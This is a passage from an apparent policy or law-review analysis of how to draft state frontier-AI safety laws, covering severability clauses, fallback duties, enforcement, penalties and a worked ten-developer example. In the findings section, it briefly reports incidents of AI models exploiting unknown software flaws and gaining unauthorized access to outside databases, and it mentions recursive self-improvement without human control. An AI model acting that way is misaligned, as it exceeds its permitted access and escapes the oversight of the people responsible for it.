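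Newer terms will need the same treatment. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, as Hashim and colleagues report. The phrase roughly means AI systems that build better AI systems without human control. A bare ban on it would leave developers guessing, since their models already write much of their code. A clearer rule might be:

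> A developer shall not begin a training run of more than 10^25 operations unless an employee has reviewed and approved the training code and data sources.

A company could comply by having a tired employee approve a million lines unread. Even so, an official can check whether the approval happened.

When a legislature can't be this specific, it can offer a safe harbour, which protects companies that take defined steps. The Texas app-store law does this for developers that follow industry standards on age ratings. A similar clause in an AI law might protect a developer that follows a named security standard. But industry could write a weak standard, and the law would then protect everyone who meets it.

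Agency guidance can also help a law survive a vagueness challenge. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a local licensing rule for shops selling drug paraphernalia, and noted that officials could clarify such a rule by regulation. Guidance works best if the agency has to issue it before the duty begins, because otherwise companies face penalties under terms the agency has not yet explained.

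### Findings and evidence

Many statutes open with findings, which state what the legislature learned and why it acted. Findings can supply reasons that a court will later ask for, though they can't save an invalid law. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent telephone messages partly because Congress had no real evidence that milder rules would fail to protect children. When *Turner* returned to the Court in 1997, the justices upheld a law making cable companies carry local television stations. Congress had held three years of hearings, and the Court asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. *Turner* involved Congress and intermediate scrutiny, so a state legislature defending a law under strict scrutiny should expect less deference.

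SB 53's findings anticipate one likely objection. Courts have suggested that states should try voluntary reporting before they compel it, and the act declares that developers' voluntary reports have not been consistent or sufficient. But it gives no examples. A drafter could replace:

> Voluntary reporting by developers has been insufficient.

with figures from a survey, invented here:

> Of the 12 developers that the committee surveyed, five published no safety test results for a model they released last year.

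This takes staff and time, and the survey may not support the bill. Findings can also help a challenger. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. California can use that sentence to show that it is regulating step by step, but a challenger could quote it to argue that the act leaves dangerous models unregulated.

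Legislators have better evidence than they did when SB 53 passed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the act (Singer et al., 2026), points out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A legislative finding that cites these incidents would be more persuasive than one about what AI might do.

The statute should also state the purpose of a disclosure. Bernal refused to treat California's training data law as an effort to combat bias because that aim appeared only in a supporter's argument in a legislative report. If legislators want to help customers compare models, they should say so in the text. They should also expect challengers to search committee reports for a less neutral motive.

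Evidence of ordinary, non-expressive applications also helps the state. California's examples of ride-share and payment apps helped defeat NetChoice's challenge to the whole Design Code, even though nobody had shown how many children use them. NetChoice can now gather evidence of that usage. The state's lawyers would have been better prepared if a legislative committee had collected usage figures in 2022.

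Listing varied services would do less to help defend a frontier AI law, because the covered companies all make general-purpose models that produce text. Legislators should instead record what the duties involve in practice. If compliance mostly means securing servers, running tests and keeping logs, the state can show that many applications of the law barely affect expression.

### Can a legislature pad a law to protect it?

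If harmless applications help a law survive a facial challenge, legislators could protect a bad law by broadening it to include more of them. In the hypothetical ban on chatbots discussing mood with minors, adding 920 shops, banks and airlines saved the law but left the 60 companies with a good constitutional claim no better off.

The Supreme Court worried about a similar tactic in *United States v. Reese* (1876). Two election inspectors in Lexington, Kentucky, had refused to count the vote of William Garner, a Black citizen. Federal prosecutors charged them under an 1870 act that punished officials for wrongly refusing votes. The Fifteenth Amendment let Congress punish refusals based on race, but the relevant sections of the act also covered refusals for other reasons. Chief Justice Morrison Waite declined to read them more narrowly, and the charges failed. He wrote that it would be dangerous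 for a legislature to "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to sort them out.

Breadth has opposite effects under *Reese* and *Moody*. In *Reese*, invalid extra applications destroyed a law that had a valid core. Under *Moody*, valid extra applications protect the invalid core of a padded law. Waite's complaint applies to both kinds of law, since the legislature leaves judges and defendants to work out where the law may operate. But *Reese* is a weak precedent for striking down a law. The decision let officials who had turned away a Black voter go free, and in *United States v. Raines* (1960) the Court declined to follow its approach to the extent that it conflicted with deciding cases on their own facts.

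Padding has several limits. It can't save a provision that is invalid for the same reason in every application, such as a duty to publish opinions about social harm, which is as objectionable for a bank as for an AI developer. It doesn't help against vagueness or as-applied challenges, so the 60 chatbot companies could still sue for themselves. The added applications must also be realistic, because *Hansen* discourages courts from deciding facial challenges on fanciful examples. Finally, every business added to the bill's coverage has a reason to lobby against it.

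The objection still has force, because as-applied suits take years and the speakers with the least money are the least likely to bring them. Courts can't easily strike down a law just for padding, because *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) bars them from invalidating an otherwise constitutional statute over an alleged bad motive. *Moody* offers a milder remedy by letting judges give more weight to a law's main uses, so a court could treat the 60 chatbots as the mood ban's main use and largely discount the airlines. No court has yet worked out how to do this consistently, so padding will sometimes work until one does.

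A drafter can tell legitimate breadth from padding by asking whether officials would ever want to enforce the rule against the added businesses. The Design Code's privacy rules pass this test, since a child's location is as sensitive in a ride-share app as on a social network. The mood ban fails it, because officials would have no reason to stop an airline's bot from asking whether a teenager is upset about a delay. Frontier AI laws leave little room for padding, because so few companies train the largest models that a challenger can examine all of them. The state will therefore have to defend the duties themselves.

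## Drafting severability, fallback and enforcement clauses

A court may block one of the duties in an AI law even if the legislature worded it carefully. The legislature can plan for this by stating in the act which parts should survive, what should replace a blocked duty, and who may enforce the rest. Legislators often copy these clauses from older bills without much debate, although the wording can determine whether a court blocks one duty or the whole act.

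### Plain clauses and clauses that cover applications

New York's RAISE Act has a plain severability clause. The governor signed the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Under that bill, a ruling against one sentence or section "shall not affect, impair, or invalidate the remainder thereof". The clause covers pieces of text, but it doesn't address a duty that is valid for one developer and invalid for another.

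The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers both invalid provisions and invalid applications, because its severability clause preserves "other provisions or applications that can be given effect". If a judge held that California couldn't make a university spin-off publish a safety framework, for reasons specific to that company, the state could cite the clause to keep the duty for everyone else. New York's lawyers could ask for the same result, since courts sometimes sever applications without a clause, but they would need other evidence that legislators wanted it.

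The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's main AI act, has no severability clause. Colorado's general severability statute applies instead. It deals with severing provisions, so the state starts from roughly the same position as New York.

None of these clauses guarantees the outcome, because judges also look for other signs of what the legislature wanted. The Ninth Circuit pointed to two cases about Costa Mesa, California. In the 2025 case, the court severed an invalid provision after reading the regulation's statement of purpose. In the 2013 case, it refused to sever because the remaining ordinance would no longer have banned the speech the city wanted to ban. A drafter who wants the security duties in an AI act to survive on their own should therefore state a separate purpose for them, such as preventing model theft, and not describe the whole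 act as a transparency measure.

Putting each duty in its own numbered section also helps. In February 2025 Judge Pitman could block five listed provisions of Texas's content-filtering law and deny the rest of the challengers' motion. California's Design Code has a similar structure. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) lists several duties that survived the March 2026 ruling and that NetChoice never challenged individually, including limits on collecting children's precise locations.

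### The Texas clause

HB 20, the Texas law on content moderation that reached the Supreme Court in *Moody*, has a much longer severability clause. The Texas Legislature cited *Leavitt v. Jane L.* by name and made severable "every provision, section, subsection, sentence, clause, phrase, or word in this Act", along with every application. It also stated that letting valid applications stand alone was a "priority". If a court finds a provision invalid on its face, it must read the provision as if legislators had limited it to the people and situations it can constitutionally cover. If a provision is vague, its clear applications remain in force.

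The clause also bars judges from refusing to sever on the ground that severing would rewrite the law. It defines an injunction as "nothing more than an edict prohibiting enforcement" that a later court may lift. This language puts Mitchell's argument against the writ of erasure into statute.

In December 2021 Judge Pitman, the first judge to consider HB 20's severability clause, held that it "does not save HB 20 from facial invalidation", because he had found both of the law's main parts unlawful and saw nothing left to preserve. The free speech group Media Coalition records that the Fifth Circuit reversed him in September 2022 by two votes to one. The Fifth Circuit upheld the whole law, so it had nothing to sever. The Supreme Court then vacated that ruling in *Moody*.

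A clause like this is good evidence of what legislators wanted, and federal judges have to take it seriously because state law governs severability. It is less persuasive as a set of orders, because a legislature can't supply the line between valid and invalid applications by telling judges to find one. Justice Breyer refused to look for that line in *Hellerstedt*. The part about vagueness is the weakest. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a few clear cases save a vague law in *Johnson*, and a company that can't tell what a rule forbids also can't tell which applications are clear.

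HB 20 has a related provision that applies the law as far as the Constitution permits "but no further". A business would have to work out what the Constitution permits to know what it must do.

### Ranking the duties

A drafter can do more with a clause that deals with particular losses:

> The legislature would have enacted sections 1, 2, 3 and 5 even if it had known that a court would hold section 4 invalid. If a court holds the exemption for small developers invalid, it shall remove the exemption and keep the duty.

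The first sentence gives a direct answer to California's volitional question. In *Matosantos*, the California Supreme Court treated clauses this specific as settling that question. In the second sentence, the legislature makes the choice that the U.S. Supreme Court had to make for Congress in *Barr*, where it removed an exemption from the robocall ban.

Congress wrote a clause of the second kind in 1977, when it reduced some Social Security benefits for spouses who also had government pensions and temporarily exempted certain people, mostly women. If a court found the exemption invalid, nobody would receive it. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, sued for equal treatment, and a trial judge thought the clause was a clever attempt to discourage lawsuits, since a winner would gain no money. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Supreme Court held that he could sue anyway, because ending the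 advantage for others would also have made the treatment equal. It then upheld the exemption. Such a clause therefore reduces what challengers can win without preventing them from suing.

Ranking duties is politically difficult because legislators have to announce which duty they would give up, and a challenger will quote the passage as a sign that they doubted the duty was valid. A ranking also can't cover every outcome. An act with five duties can lose them in 31 different combinations, so it still needs a general clause for the combinations nobody thought of.

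### Fallback duties

A fallback duty takes effect only if a court blocks the original duty. The Florida Legislature's *HB 3* (2024) includes one. The act bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain social media platforms and lets 14- and 15-year-olds hold them with a parent's consent. But "if a court enjoins the enforcement of subsection (3)", the consent rule, 14- and 15-year-olds may not hold accounts at all.

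The fallback is harsher than the consent rule it replaces. It resembles an earlier bill that Governor Ron DeSantis had vetoed that month because it gave parents no say. A platform that defeats the consent rule may bring back the ban that the rule was meant to soften. That risk might discourage a lawsuit, but the fallback gives the state little protection, because a court that thinks parental consent burdens teenagers' speech too much is unlikely to uphold a total ban. The fallback makes legal sense only if the consent rule fails for a narrower reason, such as the difficulty of verifying who a teenager's parent is.

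In June 2025 Judge Mark Walker blocked most of the law but left in force a duty to delete the account of a child under 16 when a parent asks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*. The Eleventh Circuit suspended his injunction that November in *NetChoice v. Uthmeier* (2025), so Florida could enforce the consent rule during the appeal and didn't need the fallback.

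The trigger has a flaw that *CASA* made more serious. Walker's order covered platforms outside the lawsuit, but most orders now protect only the plaintiffs. If a court blocked the consent rule for a single platform, the words "if a court enjoins" would seem to be satisfied, and the ban could begin for every other platform, including ones that had been collecting parents' consent without complaint. The clause also leaves open whether the consent rule returns if a higher court lifts the injunction. An AI bill could avoid both problems:

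> While a court order bars the state from enforcing section 4 against a developer, that developer shall instead publish the name, date and score of each safety test it has run.

This version is milder than the duty it replaces, applies only to the developer that won, and ends with the order.

Courts have been willing to apply fallbacks. A 1985 deficit law gave the comptroller general, whom Congress could remove, the power to dictate spending cuts. The law also included a fallback in which Congress itself would vote on the cuts if a court struck down that power. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) and applied the fallback instead of guessing what Congress would have wanted. But a fallback has to be constitutional too, and the same challenger can attack it in the same suit.

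New York has something close to an administrative fallback. The RAISE Act lets its oversight office consider further reporting requirements by rule, including a requirement that developers send the office their safety frameworks. If a court blocked publication of the frameworks, the office might still collect them. Developers would reply that a court blocked the Design Code's assessments even though they were confidential, but that ruling doesn't bind courts in New York.

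### Inseverability as a bargain

An inseverability clause does the reverse of the clauses above. If a court strikes down one part of an act, the clause makes other parts fail too. Legislators use it to preserve a deal, such as mandatory audits in return for protection from some lawsuits. If a court strikes down that protection, the audit requirement also ends.

The Supreme Court considered an inseverability clause in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), where it found unconstitutional an Alaska statute that distributed the state's oil income to residents according to how long they had lived there. The statute provided that if any part of the scheme was invalid, all of it was. The Court therefore saw no need to speculate about what legislators wanted, although it left the final decision on severability to Alaska's courts.

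Opponents of a bill also favor these clauses. In 2001 the US Senate voted 57 to 43 to reject a campaign finance amendment that would have tied a ban on unlimited donations to parties to new limits on political advertising. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on corporate advertising in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The donation ban survived, but it might not have if the amendment had passed.

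A narrow nonseverability clause is much less dangerous than a broad one. If the legislature traded audits for legal protection, the clause should name only those two sections, leaving out testing and security. A clause under which the act "is repealed" once any court holds part of it invalid could end the law for everybody, even when the court's order protects only one company. The legislature would then have given the plaintiff the universal relief that *CASA* stops a federal judge from giving. Requiring a final judgment from an appeals court would at least prevent a single trial judge's prediction of the outcome from ending the act.

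### Who enforces the act

The choice of enforcer decides whom a company can sue and what it gains by winning. The three AI laws mostly rely on state attorneys general:

| Law | Severability clause | Who can enforce it | Maximum civil penalty | Time to correct a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Provisions and applications | Attorney general; employees who suffer retaliation | $1 million per violation | None |
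| RAISE Act (New York) | Provisions | Attorney general; oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register | None |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | None | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, under general consumer law | 60 days, until 2030 |

When only the attorney general can enforce a duty, an injunction against that one official gives a developer nearly complete protection. This makes the law easy to challenge but keeps the challenge orderly. Enforcement also depends on one office's budget. Colorado gave its attorney general's department $46,190 to implement its new law in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

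SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer challenging its duty to publish basic transparency reports might struggle to show a credible threat of enforcement. Under the whistleblower rules, an employee can sue the company, ask for an immediate order and recover legal fees, so an injunction against the attorney general wouldn't stop those cases.

When an agency also enforces a law, challengers have a second defendant to sue. A developer that challenged New York's act would have to sue the head of the oversight office as well as the attorney general, or the office could still fine it for not filing the required disclosure statement. The state also charges large developers proportional shares of the office's running costs. If seven of ten developers won an order against those charges, the office would have to cut its work or charge the other three more.

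### Private suits and Texas SB 8

Private enforcement can make an injunction against officials much less useful. HB 20 lets users sue a platform even if a court has barred the attorney general from enforcing the law, unless that court's decision binds the judge hearing the new case. The law also stops the platform from relying on a judgment it won against someone else. Users who sue under HB 20 can get only a declaration, an injunction and legal fees. Florida's HB 3 allows damages of up to $10,000 for a minor account holder, on top of state penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. A platform with 100,000 underage accounts could in theory owe $1 billion in private suits even after defeating the state in court.

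Texas went further with SB 8, a 2021 law that banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The law barred state officials from enforcing the ban and instead let almost anyone sue a person who performed or assisted an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000 plus legal fees. Clinics couldn't bring an ordinary *Ex parte Young* suit, because no official was threatening to enforce the ban.

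In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), abortion clinics challenging Texas's SB 8 sued a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general, medical licensing officials and a private opponent of abortion. Justice Gorsuch wrote that judges and clerks are not proper defendants, since they decide and file cases and are not the clinics' adversaries. A party that thinks a judge is wrong can appeal. The attorney general had no power under SB 8 that a court could block, and an order against him would not have bound private plaintiffs. The Court let the suit against the licensing officials continue, but in March 2022 the Texas Supreme Court held that they couldn't enforce the ban either, which ended the challenge.

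Critics object that blocking early review lets an invalid law succeed by frightening people. Abortions in Texas fell by about half in SB 8's first month, though very few people sued under it. Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented in part, thought Texas had designed the law to nullify the Court's rulings. Justice Sotomayor warned that other states would use the same method against other rights, and in 2022 California used it against sellers of certain guns. Justice Gorsuch answered that people often have to raise their constitutional rights as a defence when sued, and that a law's chilling effect doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a federal injunction.

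For speech, the critics have the better argument. Suppose a law lets anyone collect $10,000 for each misleading answer a chatbot gives about a candidate. A developer might win every case, because the First Amendment also limits private suits, as the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). But 1,000 disputed answers would put $10 million at risk, and under SB 8's rules a winning defendant couldn't recover its legal fees. The developer would probably stop its chatbot from discussing candidates, even accurately. The overbreadth rule exists to prevent such self-censorship, and it helps much less if nobody can use it before the suits begin.

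Private suits are still useful where the state has few staff. A bill can limit them to people injured by a violation, and to conduct duties such as protecting stored data. It can leave enforcement of publication duties to an official whom developers can sue before enforcement begins. Limiting who may sue also helps the state on the merits, because Judge Mendez counted AB 2839's broad right to sue against the law.

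### Cure periods, dates and penalties

California lost the Design Code's 90-day cure period, which let businesses fix violations, because its text depended on an invalid duty. Colorado's cure period doesn't depend on another duty. It requires the attorney general to offer a company 60 days whenever a fix seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Colorado's cure period also expires on January 1, 2030. If a court blocks the cure period before then, the expiration date should help the state argue that the duties survive, because it shows that legislators expected them to operate eventually without a cure period. A challenger could answer that legislators wanted the cure period most in the first years, when the rules would be unfamiliar. The legislature could have removed the doubt by stating whether the duties should survive without the cure period.

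Effective dates affect when a company can sue and over what. Colorado's attorney general could begin writing rules when the governor signed the bill on May 14, 2026, but the main duties start on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's pending challenge could delay those duties. Some of the rules are also due on January 1, so businesses might get the final details on the day they have to comply. Starting each duty 90 days after its rules are final would be fairer, but an attorney general could then suspend the law indefinitely by never finishing the rules. A drafter could prevent this by also setting a latest start date for each duty.

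A legislature can also stagger the duties, starting with those least vulnerable to legal challenge. If security and incident-reporting duties begin a year before a more vulnerable publication duty, developers will already have paid to comply with them when they sue over publication, and a court will have less reason to block the whole law while it decides the case. The drawback is that the public gets the published information a year later.

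Large penalties encourage compliance but also encourage lawsuits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so some developers might choose to pay the fine rather than publish what the law requires. Very heavy penalties, however, can themselves be unconstitutional. In *Ex parte Young*, railways and their staff faced such heavy punishment under a Minnesota law for overcharging that nobody dared to test the rates in court. The Supreme Court held that this alone made the penalty provisions invalid. A drafter can reduce that risk by stating that penalties don't build up while a reasonable, promptly filed challenge is pending.

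### One bill, worked through

Suppose a state passes an AI safety act that covers ten developers and has five duties:

1. Test each model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Store models on systems that meet a named security standard.
3. Report model thefts and serious accidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.
4. Publish an essay on how the developer's models could endanger society.
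5. Offer no feature that is "materially detrimental" to users' well-being.

Ten developers with five duties each make 50 pairs of a duty and a developer. Only the attorney general can enforce the act.

Suppose one developer sues, and the judge holds that duty 4 compels speech and is invalid for everyone, but issues an order that protects only the plaintiff. If duty 4 is severable, the plaintiff escapes that duty and 49 of the 50 developer-duty pairs remain enforceable. If the act is inseverable, the plaintiff escapes all five duties and 45 pairs remain. Now suppose a trade association wins such an order for seven of the developers. The order removes seven pairs if duty 4 is severable, leaving 43, and 35 pairs if the act is inseverable, leaving 15.

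An appeals court then affirms, but the ruling removes no more pairs until the other three developers sue and win by citing the precedent. Once all ten developers have orders, 40 pairs survive under the severable act and none under the inseverable one.

The developers next challenge duty 5, and a court finds it too vague, as the Ninth Circuit did with similar wording in the Design Code. Under the severable act, each protected developer is now free of two duties. The ruling changes nothing under the inseverable act, because its protected developers were already free of every duty.

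| Developers that an order protects | Severable, duty 4 invalid | Severable, duties 4 and 5 invalid | Inseverable, either or both invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 48 | 45 |
| 7 | 43 | 36 | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

When all ten developers are protected, the severable act still keeps its testing, security and incident-reporting duties in force for each of them. This result depends on how the duties are drafted as well as on the severability clause. If duty 1 had required developers to test for "the dangers described in the essay", it would probably have failed with duty 4, leaving 20 pairs of duty and developer in force instead of 30.

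If a fallback clause required each developer excused from the essay to publish its test scores instead, the state would have a fourth working duty and 40 pairs, though ten of them would be weaker than the originals. With a self-repealing inseverability clause, by contrast, the first developer's win could end all 50 pairs at once.

The table would be misleading if users could also sue to enforce duty 4, because the attorney general couldn't enforce it against the seven association members but their own customers could.
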